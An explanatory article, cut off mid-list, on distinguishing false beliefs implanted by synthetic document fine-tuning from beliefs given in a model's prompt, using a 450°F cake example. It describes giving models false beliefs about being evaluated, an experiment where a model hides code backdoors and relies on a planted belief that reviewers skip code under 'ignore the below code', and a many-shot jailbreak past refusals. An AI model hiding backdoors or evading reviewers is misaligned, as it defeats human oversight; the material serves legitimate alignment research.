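# Telling beliefs implanted by fine-tuning apart from beliefs supplied in a language model's context

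## Knowledge in the weights, statements in the prompt, and what counts as belief

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers can get such a model to assert something false either by training it further on text that takes the falsehood for granted or by putting the falsehood in the instructions it reads before answering. The results can be hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation.

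Cakes normally bake at about 350°F (175°C). One copy of a model might be given extra training on thousands of articles, textbook passages and recipes in which professional bakers set the oven to 450°F. Another copy might get no extra training, but have a line at the top of its instructions that gives 450°F as the standard temperature. When asked for a sponge recipe, either copy may well write 450°F without any sign of doubt. The first copy has an *implanted fact*, and the second has a *prompted fact*. Both are compared with *genuine knowledge*, which is whatever the model learned in its original training.

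*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) uses the cake example to study *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF), extra training on many machine-written documents that presuppose a chosen claim. Its false baking advice also recommends frozen butter. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) keeps the example, in a version that also calls for olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

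### Weights, context and activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens and is then processed separately. The last token's vector after the last layer determines a probability for every possible next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model should rate "Louisiana" as likely and "banana" as very unlikely. The vectors computed along the way are the model's *activations*, which exist only while the model processes a particular text.

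The *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine what each layer does to those vectors. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each prediction the weights are adjusted slightly to make the correct token a little more probable. *Fine-tuning* is any later round of training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so each new conversation starts from the same state.

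The *context* is everything the model takes as input when it produces the next token: the system prompt (instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Deleting the sentence that states a prompted fact removes the fact, because it exists only in the context, but no such deletion removes an implanted fact, which is stored in the weights.

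The separation is not entirely clean. The copy with 450°F in its prompt still has 350°F in its weights, so it carries both temperatures. Fine-tuning may not erase the old value either. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on making models forget things, in which the true information often remained in the weights. Information from either source also has to reach the same final activation vectors before it can affect the model's answer. That is one reason similar answers reveal so little, and why several of the tests look at activations in earlier layers.

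### Why researchers want models to hold false beliefs

Making a model believe something false can help with safety testing, because a model that notices it is being evaluated may behave well during the evaluation and badly afterwards. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes avoiding this by giving the model a false belief about its situation, such as that no evaluation is going on. Researchers also build "model organisms" by deliberately giving models a known flaw or hidden belief, then check whether auditors can find it.

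Another use is to overwrite dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine, among other things. They then used a jailbreak prompt containing 400 examples to get past the model's refusals, and it almost always produced the wrong instructions.

These uses need different degrees of belief. Wang and colleagues note that greater uncertainty may be enough for a model that might misjudge how closely it is being watched. A falsehood meant to protect a poison recipe has to withstand determined attempts to get past it. SDF also requires a new training run for each new set of facts, while adding a sentence to a prompt costs almost nothing, so there would be no reason to do the training if the sentence worked as well.

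Anthropic now uses SDF beyond experiments with false facts, in the alignment training of its Claude models, using documents consistent with the principles it has written for them. Wang and colleagues advise caution about implanting false beliefs outside research, partly because models that come to expect it may stop trusting what people tell them. If a developer implants falsehoods in a widely used model, they recommend telling the model that this has happened, though not necessarily which facts are false.

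### What "belief" can mean for a language model

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger likewise mean only that the model behaves as if it believed. A behavioural definition is attractive because anyone can test it by asking questions, but a model that is only pretending can also satisfy it. A model told to play a baker from a world where cakes are baked at 450°F could do so over a very wide range of questions, and few people would want to call that belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has "realized" it. The model's recipes alone would not show whether it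 was playing the baker or had realized the role.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model. With people, one can offer a bet and see which side they take. A language model cannot collect its winnings, and its behaviour consists almost entirely of text. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in it, which they cannot do with a brain. So the thing to look for, on this view, is an internal marking of sentences as true or false that the model uses in deciding what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a marking belief-like, and a marking can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

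- *Accuracy*: on matters where the model ought to be right, the marking should mostly agree with the facts.
- *Coherence*: rewording a sentence should leave its marking unchanged, and negating the sentence should reverse it.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the marking should work for cities, numbers and cakes alike.
- *Use*: the marking should affect the output. If researchers alter it so that "umbrellas keep people dry" reads as false, the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse.

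To apply the accuracy requirement to a fact that is false by design, Herrmann and Levinstein first establish the method on things the model surely has right, then extend it to errors. In the cake case, this means finding out how the model marks ordinary truths before testing whether it marks the 450°F claim the same way. But in any convenient set of test sentences, the true ones also tend to share other properties, such as being widely accepted or easy to verify online, and a detector could have learned any of these instead.

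Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, borrow a standard from the philosophical study of *belief revision*, or how a rational agent should take in new information. Their benchmark is a Bayesian agent, which holds each claim with some probability and shifts the probabilities of related claims by definite amounts when it gets new evidence. A rational baker who came to believe that cakes need 450°F would also revise beliefs about baking times, burnt crusts and the wear on ovens, but nobody can say exactly by how much. The revisions are even harder to specify for bigger falsehoods. Hase and colleagues ask what would follow if the moon were made of cheese, and whether the Apollo astronauts would then have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

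They also doubt that models have the kind of beliefs that can be edited. Pretraining text comes from millions of authors who disagree, so a model may be better described as a simulator of many agents, each with its own beliefs. It is then unclear whose belief the new training changes. Or the model may resemble a database, which stores entries whether or not they agree. Even if a model does have one set of beliefs aimed at truth, predicting the next word in a fixed body of text never required it to practise revising them, and a little more prediction training may not produce anything like a rational revision.

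Some evidence counts against these doubts. Fine-tuning towards truthful answers pushes models towards a single, more consistent outlook, and Hase and colleagues cite work in which models learned more readily from sources that had proved informative. But their doubts still make any failed test harder to interpret. If a retrained model writes 450°F in a recipe and 350°F in a short story, the training method may have been weak, the model may be poor at keeping any belief consistent, or it may be imitating two different authors.

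All this contributes to a more general objection, that language models have only a loose collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs. One of Wang and colleagues' own results illustrates the difficulty. A model that they had fine-tuned on a false law of gravity used that law to solve a physics problem, yet recognised it as false when they presented the true and false accounts together. There may be no good answer to the question of what the model "really" believed.

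The best reply to the objection gives up crispness and keeps measurement. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from a view in philosophy called interpretationism, on which a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. They represent the belief as a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of confidence that something is the case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their main formula is

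logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model chooses "yes", and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). The coefficient βⱼ sets how sharply the choice responds to the belief. The tipping point, where both choices are equally likely, is at logit(*z*) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. An observer who has estimated these coefficients on some cases can infer *z* in a new case from a few of the model's answers and predict the rest.

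Smolin and Wilder tried this with 16 different prompts for each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index of correct ranking, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

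Those cases all concerned uncertain matters, where a degree of confidence is natural, and none involved a planted falsehood. The result still answers the sweeping version of the objection, because it shows that a tendency can be graded and a little inconsistent and yet predict what a capable model will do next.

Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to one running instance with its particular context, or to a persona the model has adopted. They found that the inferred beliefs shift noticeably as an instance reasons, so an instance's beliefs can differ from the underlying model's. The claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F could at most be a belief of the instance if it was supplied in the prompt, but could be a belief of the model itself if it was implanted by fine-tuning.

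### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues make these ideas testable. They define *belief depth* as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. This comparison avoids much of the philosophical dispute. If "belief" is the wrong word for a model's relation to the implanted 450°F, it may be equally wrong for the 350°F learned in pretraining, but the two can still be compared. They measure the resemblance along three axes.

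*Generality* is whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. To test this, one might ask the model for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run and how long they last.

*Robustness* is whether the model still holds to the claim under scrutiny. The experimenter can warn the model that its recent training contained something false, ask it to find the errors in a passage that recommends 450°F, let it reason for longer, or have a second model argue against it over several turns.

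*Internal representation* is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. Researchers usually measure this with a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

Generality and internal representation have clear counterparts among Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Robustness has almost none, because Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. A claim can do well on one axis and badly on another, which is a reason to report the axes separately.

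### Storage, acceptance and source

Three questions about the 450°F answer are easy to confuse: where the claim is stored, whether the model treats it as true, and whether the model can report where it came from. Answering one does not answer the others.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model acted on a false claim stored in its weights but rejected the claim on reflection. They instructed the model to hide backdoors (secret points of entry) in the code it wrote, and they implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code under a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, which would have given it away. Yet when it had to judge between the true and false accounts, it almost never favoured the false one. Putting the same claim in the system prompt also led the model to add the comments, so this behaviour couldn't show whether the claim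 was stored in the weights.

Sutradhar and Roger want the model to treat the false fact as its own knowledge, so they count an answer as a failure if it follows the fact but attributes it to the prompt, with a phrase like "the provided facts say". This would be too strict as a general test of belief, because a person can name the cookbook that gave them an oven temperature and still believe it. Omitting the source doesn't prove belief either, since developers can train a model to leave such remarks out. Studies differ in how they count answers that name the prompt when they report a *belief rate*, the share of responses that follow the false fact. Two belief rates are comparable only if both studies count these answers the same way.

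### How plausible the false fact is

How a claim reached the model is some evidence of whether the model accepts it, but the strength of that evidence depends on the claim. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that researchers usually assume a model adopts whatever its prompt states, and that this assumption is less reliable for implausible claims, which the model may not fully adopt. Prior knowledge can also make a claim harder to implant by fine-tuning, so Slocum and colleagues sort their false facts into four categories that roughly track this difficulty.

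| Category | Example of a false fact | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic scientific or historical knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, once one looks closely |
| Before knowledge cutoff (BKC) | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league | Reports of the real event in the training data |
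| After knowledge cutoff (AKC) | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends, so the same event can be after the knowledge cutoff (AKC) for one model and before it (BKC) for its successor. The claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F counts as egregious. Any model was trained on many recipes that use 350°F, so this claim is a demanding test for either method.

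AKC facts have the opposite problem. Slocum and colleagues mostly chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and built each falsehood by supposing that the event had not happened. A model whose training data ends before the event can rate the false version as more likely from the start. Its agreement with an AKC falsehood therefore means little until someone has asked the original model the same question, without the extra training or the prompt.

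## Preparing the same false fact both ways

To compare an implanted fact with a prompted one, an experimenter needs copies of the same model, one fine-tuned on a false claim and another given the same claim in its context. Much of the work is in implementing both methods well, because either can look weak if the experimenter does it badly.

### From one description to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues begin with a *universe context*, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. For the cake example, the description has to state that cakes bake at 450°F and explain who recommends this temperature, why it is supposed to work and what else follows from it. The detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or some mechanism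 might preserve it. Unless the universe context specifies which, different documents may contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues write these descriptions in pairs, one for the false claim and one for the truth it is meant to replace. A language model can then generate test questions that have different answers under the two descriptions, and the experimenter can ask the implanted and prompted copies the same questions.

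A second language model turns the false description into documents in several stages:

1. *Key facts.* In Wang and colleagues' version, the writing model first reduces the description to a list of short claims, and the later stages work through them one at a time.
2. *Document types.* It lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. *Document ideas.* It plans specific documents of each type. For the cake claim, one might be a trade magazine's guide to choosing ovens for a new bakery.
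4. *Full documents.* It writes out each plan, usually several times.
5. *Revision.* It criticises each document and rewrites it once.

The last stage, revision, increases belief less than it first seemed to. Wang and colleagues originally reported a large increase, but in June 2025 they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context. Some drafts contradicted that context, and revision was repairing them. With the bug fixed, revision gave a smaller benefit. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helps, while a second leaves belief unchanged or slightly lower.

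Their documents average about 500 tokens, so a set of 40,000 contains about 20 million tokens. Generating one set cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, or $16 with OpenAI's even smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Training on the documents

Before training, Slocum and colleagues add the prefix DOCTAG to every synthetic document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection. Both steps are meant to stop the fact from leaking into answers about unrelated subjects.

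The prefix works through a detail of the training. The model learns the documents by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, and the training reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ *m*ₜ · log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *m*ₜ is normally 1. For the tokens of the prefix, the experimenters set *m*ₜ to 0, which is called masking. The model still reads the prefix, but training never pushes it to produce one. It therefore learns what kind of text follows DOCTAG, and has less reason to become more likely to bring up cakes everywhere else. When Slocum and colleagues removed the mask and trained on the prefix too, belief in the false facts fell, most clearly on the harder tests. Sutradhar and Roger later put tags to a different use, training one model on documents about many facts, each document preceded by its fact in a tag.

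These experiments usually start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta has already trained as a chat assistant. When a user later asks for a sponge recipe, the question has no DOCTAG and doesn't look like a textbook page. An answer of 450°F therefore shows that the claim has carried over from one kind of text to another.

Adjusting all 70 billion weights would be expensive, so Slocum and colleagues use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). It leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it was and learns a small correction to add to it:

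*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a *d* × *d* matrix, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*. The rank, *r*, limits how complicated the correction can be. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, the setting Slocum and colleagues normally use, *A* and *B* together contain about one million. The correction stays separate from *W*, so an experimenter can remove it and recover the original model exactly.

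Even rank 64 is more than a single fact needs, and a false fact of this kind seems to take up very little room in the weights. With rank 1, the smallest possible correction, belief was much weaker after one pass through the 40,000 documents but strong after ten.

### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues trained separate models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. When asked directly, the models trained on 10,000 documents largely answered in line with the subtle falsehoods and the false events dated before the knowledge cutoff. Belief in egregious facts, the category that includes the cake claim, continued to increase with more documents.

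The less plausible facts also benefited from a larger number of distinct documents. In one comparison, Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but repeated a smaller set of documents more often. Belief in the more plausible facts hardly fell. For the false claim that code reviewers skip anything under an "ignore below" comment, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the belief rate on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%, excluding unclear answers.

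Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. The number of prompts made little difference when they asked the models about the fact directly, but models trained on more varied documents used it much more in related tasks. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the same page about cakes might give the false baking temperature when asked for it, yet fail to apply it when planning a bakery's kitchen. An experimenter who used only paraphrases could then mistake a fault in the documents for a limit of fine-tuning.

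The documents do not need to look real. Slocum and colleagues started with deliberately poor ones, which were vague, contradicted the universe context in places and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context raised belief substantially, as did making them state its content more clearly and directly, but making them more realistic had much less effect.

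Belief was also about the same whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no one. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this changed so much of the text that the cause is hard to isolate.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Either notice weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked, the models could easily point out the notice and recognise that the documents were untrustworthy. They either did not use that ability during training or used it and absorbed the claims anyway. Training the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF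 before implanting the fact did not reduce belief.

An instruction to pretend did prevent implantation. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats consistent with the false fact, each beginning with a system prompt that labelled the fact as false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed that prompt for the tests, the model no longer followed the fact. They attribute this to training having changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The result matters for separating the two routes because the model's use of the false claim still depended on the prompt, even though training had changed the weights and the training text was full of the claim.

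Chats without that instruction can implant a fact. They worked about as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, and less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice. In one of the training chats for the cake claim, the assistant recommends 450°F to someone designing a course for apprentice chefs, and justifies it by citing a dark crust, rapid rising and a real baking textbook. Plain expository passages about the fact, with no document around them, did worse than documents even with the same number of tokens.

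All these results concern machine-written text. Wang and colleagues tested how well such text substitutes for the documents models normally learn from, using true events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. Their synthetic documents implanted these events about as well as real pretraining documents did, and sometimes better.

### Which facts take, and in which models

An experimenter can partly predict how strongly a model will adopt a false fact before generating any training documents. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the false one. Across their 24 facts, a normalised average of these values predicted how strongly the trained models would follow each fact. The fit had an *r*² near 0.6 on most tests, accounting for about 60% of the variation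 between facts. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

The exact figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from 24 facts, many chosen to fall at opposite ends of the scale. It is safer to conclude that an experimenter should never compare an implanted fact with a *different* prompted fact. If the implanted claim were about a golfer's contract and the prompted one about cakes, the implanted claim might look more deeply believed simply because it was more plausible to the model from the start.

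The results give little evidence that larger models are better at rejecting false documents. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts into Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. On open-ended questions, belief was already close to its maximum and stayed roughly flat as size increased. Belief rose with size when the models had to choose between a true and a false option, or compare full descriptions of the true and false worlds. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from limited training text. Wang and colleagues found that belief in their egregious facts was roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability.

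Slocum and colleagues developed their recipe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which also had the highest scores. Gemma, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off, scored about 20% lower on the two harder tests. Llama may be unusually easy to implant beliefs in, or the recipe may fit it best.

The most capable family tested was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered no way to train on plain documents, so these models were trained on synthetic chats instead. Belief was strong and increased with model size, but the different training format makes these scores hard to compare with those of the other families. The models in every family date from 2025 or earlier, so the flat and rising trends may not hold for stronger models.

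### When the model knows the fact but doesn't use it

The standard recipe aims for a model that brings up the implanted fact only when it is relevant. But a model prepared with SDF for a safety evaluation often states the fact correctly when asked, yet shows no sign of it in its reasoning or actions during the evaluation. By 2026 some evaluators were dropping the DOCTAG prefix, and in some experiments the ordinary web text as well, so that the fact would come up more readily.

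They also used fewer, longer documents, about 9,600 averaging around 2,100 tokens each. The total of 20.5 million tokens is almost the same as in the standard recipe. With the total amount of training fixed, they compared one, three, five and seven passes through the documents. Three passes often gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, even though this meant using fewer distinct documents.

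Another remedy is to write documents closer to the situation where the model will have to use the fact. If the evaluation involves programming a smart oven, documents about oven software are more likely to help than general articles on baking. A cruder version is to put the evaluation's own prompts at the top of the training documents. This improved recall the most, but some models began to write like web pages and became much worse chat assistants.

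Both remedies have a drawback for research on belief depth. If the training documents already connect 450°F with oven software, a model that writes 450°F into an oven program shows less generality than one that does so without having seen that connection in training. An evaluator who only needs the model to act on the fact can accept this drawback.

Large document sets also have flaws that are easy to miss without reading some of the documents. Language models tend to repeat themselves, and one collection contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times. Generation prompts that included random names and a list of things to avoid helped reduce the repetition.

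The most visible damage appears at the end of replies. A model may answer properly but fail to produce the token that ends its turn, and then continue with random words or something like a web page. This happened in roughly 2% to 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but almost never with Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It probably happens because the synthetic documents lack chat formatting, though adding end-of-turn tokens to them was not enough to fix it. Some of the trained models also scored lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects.

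Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found only minimal effects on capability. The two results came from different models and training recipes, so they needn't conflict. Leaving out ordinary text is one plausible cause of damage, since a model trained only on new material can lose skills that the material doesn't exercise. A more expensive alternative is to train on the false documents first and do the chat training afterwards. In one set of experiments with Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the resulting model acted on the implanted facts and was as capable as a version without them.

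Such damage complicates a comparison with prompting even when it has nothing to do with the fact. If only the implanted copy rambles, a judge could tell the copies apart without learning anything about belief. A general loss of reasoning ability could also make the implanted copy worse at finding the flaw in the 450°F claim, which would look like firmer belief.

### Giving the prompt a fair chance

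The prompted copy needs more than the sentence "Cakes are baked at 450°F" at the top of its context, because the implanted copy was trained on 20 million tokens of explanation, examples and supporting detail. If the implanted copy held to the claim more consistently than a copy given one unsupported sentence, the reason might be the amount of supporting material rather than whether the claim was in the weights or the prompt.

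Slocum and colleagues therefore tried several forms of prompting:

- *The best of 20 prompts.* They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible. They tried each one on a test that shows the model the true and false universe contexts together and asks which is more likely, then used the winner everywhere else.
- *Many-shot dialogue.* They put the universe context in the system prompt and followed it with 20 ready-made exchanges. In eight of them, the assistant answered questions about the fact falsely. The other twelve gave true answers about unrelated matters, to keep the model generally truthful.
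- *The pasted universe context.* They put the description straight into the system prompt, without any further argument.
- *An instruction to pretend.* They gave the model the false universe context and told it to answer every question as if it were true.

The selected prompts worked best overall, followed by the many-shot dialogues. Pasting in the universe context did worse on every test. It is the natural way to give both copies the same information, because the documents were made from it, but equal information is not enough to make the methods equally persuasive.

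The instruction to pretend, by contrast, shows how a model behaves when it is openly playing along. Such a model did well on ordinary questions about the false fact, but its scores fell when Slocum and colleagues also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. If a copy with the fact implanted by fine-tuning behaved the same way, pretence could explain its answers too.

The best of 20 prompts, chosen by its score on one test, will usually score a little higher on that test than it would on fresh questions, because some of its lead is luck. This bias favours prompting, so it cannot explain a result in which SDF comes out ahead. On the other tests, however, one of the rejected prompts might have done better. For each kind of test, a stricter experimenter could choose the prompt on one set of questions and report results on another.

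Combining the two methods did not reliably strengthen belief. When Slocum and colleagues gave the selected system prompts to models that already had the fact implanted, belief rose marginally for subtle facts and for events before the knowledge cutoff, but fell significantly for egregious facts. This may be because insistent arguments for an absurd claim draw attention to its absurdity. In a comparison, the implanted copy's prompt should therefore not state the fact.

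### Editing the weights directly

Slocum and colleagues tested a third method, AlphaEdit, which changes the weights without any training on documents. It is one of a family of *model editing* techniques that look for where a model stores a fact and rewrite it there. The experimenter specifies a subject (the best temperature for baking cakes), the old value (350°F) and the new one (450°F).

AlphaEdit first looks for a layer that holds the old fact. It records the activation vector that represents the subject there, called the key *k*, and the vector *v* that should lead to the new answer. It then calculates a change Δ to one of the layer's weight matrices *W* such that

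(*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*, with Δ*K*₀ = 0

The columns of *K*₀ are keys collected from ordinary text, in this case 20,000 samples from Wikipedia. The second condition requires the change to have no effect on these keys, so that the model's other knowledge stays the same.

Editing a fact as a subject and a value suits a simple swap, such as moving the capital of France from Paris to Rome. A universe context contains many connected claims, so Slocum and colleagues had to break it into single sentences and force each one into that form. In their false account of a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas, for example, an edit containing only the claim that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48% leaves out which amendment it was, so the model cannot connect it with the other edits. A longer sentence supplies the missing context, but the edit's key is the activation at the end of the subject, which also carries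 information about all the words before it. The edit then becomes attached to that wording instead of to the Kansas vote.

Writing many more versions of each claim did not consistently help. Slocum and colleagues report that the edited models largely failed to use the facts in indirect reasoning, where both prompted and SDF models succeeded. AlphaEdit is still a useful comparison because it puts the claim in the weights, as SDF does, and its failure shows that storing a claim there is not enough to make a model apply it widely.

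### Controls

The implanted copy could answer 450°F and pass a test of belief for several reasons, even if the training produced nothing like knowledge of the claim. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

| Control | In the cake example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched model | The original model, with no extra training and no false prompt | The model already leaned towards the false answer, or the question gave it away |
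| Implanted true facts | A model trained on synthetic documents about something true | The test reacts to recent training or machine-written text, whether or not the claim is true |
| Facts never implanted | Ordinary facts that appear in neither the new documents nor the prompt | The test fails to recognise genuine knowledge in the first place |
| A different false fact | A model trained on false documents about Roman concrete, then asked about cakes | Training on any set of falsehoods makes the model careless or easily led |

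Even questions that look neutral need a baseline from the untouched model. Wang and colleagues wrote four-option questions about their false facts, so random guessing should score 25%. Models that had never seen the false documents scored higher, because they could sometimes work out the expected answer from the wording.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, and kept another 20 facts out of the training. The true facts went through the same pipeline as the false ones, so any difference between the two groups is less likely to come from the pipeline itself. To reduce computation, they left out the ordinary web text, so this model's training differed slightly from that of the models with one implanted fact.

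The model trained on a different false fact can control for side effects of fine-tuning, which the untouched model cannot. It went through the same kind of training as the cake model, so it may have the same problems, including rambling replies. If it still recommends 350°F, the cake documents are the likely reason that the cake model does not. The cake model can likewise serve as the control for questions about Roman concrete.

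The prompted copy also needs controls. One is an equally long and insistent system prompt about Roman concrete, which tests whether forceful prompts in general change what the model writes about baking. Another is a prompt arguing for the true temperature, 350°F, which shows how the model treats a claim in its context when nothing in its weights contradicts it.

It also helps to check, before running harder tests, that both copies give the false answer at similar rates when asked directly. If one copy gives 450°F in 90% of its answers and the other in only 50%, a later difference between them may only reflect this initial difference.

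## Removing the prompt and comparing the model with its earlier version

The easiest way to tell the two cake models apart is to open a new conversation with an empty system prompt and ask how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. The prompted copy goes back to 350°F, while the implanted copy still answers 450°F.

Without the prompt, the prompted copy is the original model, so it must answer as the original does. The informative test is therefore of the implanted copy. Because models choose their words partly at random, the experimenter asks this copy several versions of the question, many times each, and compares its share of 450°F answers with the original model's. The original model should almost never say 450°F for cakes, but it may already favour a falsehood about an event after its knowledge cutoff.

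The experimenter has to remove everything from the context that could contain the claim. If the model recommended 450°F earlier in the conversation, deleting the system prompt leaves that reply in the context, and the model can stay consistent with it. Notes saved from past conversations and pages fetched by a search tool can also contain the claim.

### What a fresh conversation settles

If the model still gives 450°F with nothing else in its context, and the original model does not, the claim must come from the changed weights. But if the claim disappears with the prompt, training on it may still have changed the weights, as happened with the model that Slocum and colleagues trained to pretend.

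Sutradhar and Roger ran a version of this test while choosing a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They wanted a model that would follow a false fact when, and only when, it appeared in a tag in the prompt. Three learning rates produced the same level of belief with the tag present, but only the lowest kept belief at the original model's level when the tag was removed. At the two higher rates, the model had begun to assert the false facts without the tag, which testing only with the tag would not have shown.

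None of this shows whether the model treats the claim as true. A model that had learned to recite 450°F without using it for anything else would still pass. The prompted copy's return to 350°F also doesn't show that it was only weakly committed to the claim while the prompt was there, because the test removes the prompt, whose influence one might want to measure.

Someone who has only a recorded transcript of a model recommending 450°F can't run the test if that version of the model is no longer available to them. The test can also mislead chatbot users. Companies often place a hidden system prompt before every conversation, so opening a new chat does not empty the context. If that prompt contained the baking claim, the claim would persist in every new chat and look implanted. Anyone who can download the weights can avoid this by running the model with a context they control completely.

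### Facts that come up uninvited

The fresh-conversation test also requires the auditor to know what to ask about. An auditor who suspects that a model has an implanted fact, but doesn't know that it concerns cakes, could ask about hundreds of subjects and miss it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents happens to make the search easier, because it makes the model bring up the subject unprompted. Slocum and colleagues call this increased *salience*.

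One of the false facts concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In the false version, the drug had strong trial results and unanimous approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, although the real approval was controversial. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned the implanted subject much more often than the original model did, even in answers to loosely related questions. The Relyvrio model gave the drug as an example when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. When asked how to make a committee vote moving in a novel, it invented a doctor whose sister had died of ALS and who was now reviewing the Relyvrio results.

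Slocum and colleagues counted any mention of the subject, whether the details were true or false, so these scores measure how readily the model mentions the subject and don't show whether it accepts the claim.

Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and asked them to guess what it was. For some facts, the models trained on the documents alone named the right subject. These models named the implanted fact at a similar rate when told that the recent training information was *true*. They seem to have offered whatever subject came most easily, with no sign that they had marked it as false. A single question often failed to bring out the fact, and a four-turn conversation with a second model worked better. The second model did not know the fact but had instructions to help find it.

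Asking the model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs was also an effective way to find the fact, because the documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. A model trained on hundreds of articles that call baking cakes at 450°F a surprising discovery will tend to bring up cakes when asked about surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues advise keeping such language out of the documents when building a model for auditors to practise on, since otherwise one simple question can reveal the fact.

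These questions belong in a fresh conversation too. A long system prompt about baking might also push cakes into unrelated answers.

### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

With access to the original model as well, an experimenter can look for the same bias without asking about anything. The method, activation differencing, has four steps:

1. *Run both models on unrelated text.* Slocum and colleagues used 2,000 samples of web text and recorded the activations at layer 15 of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
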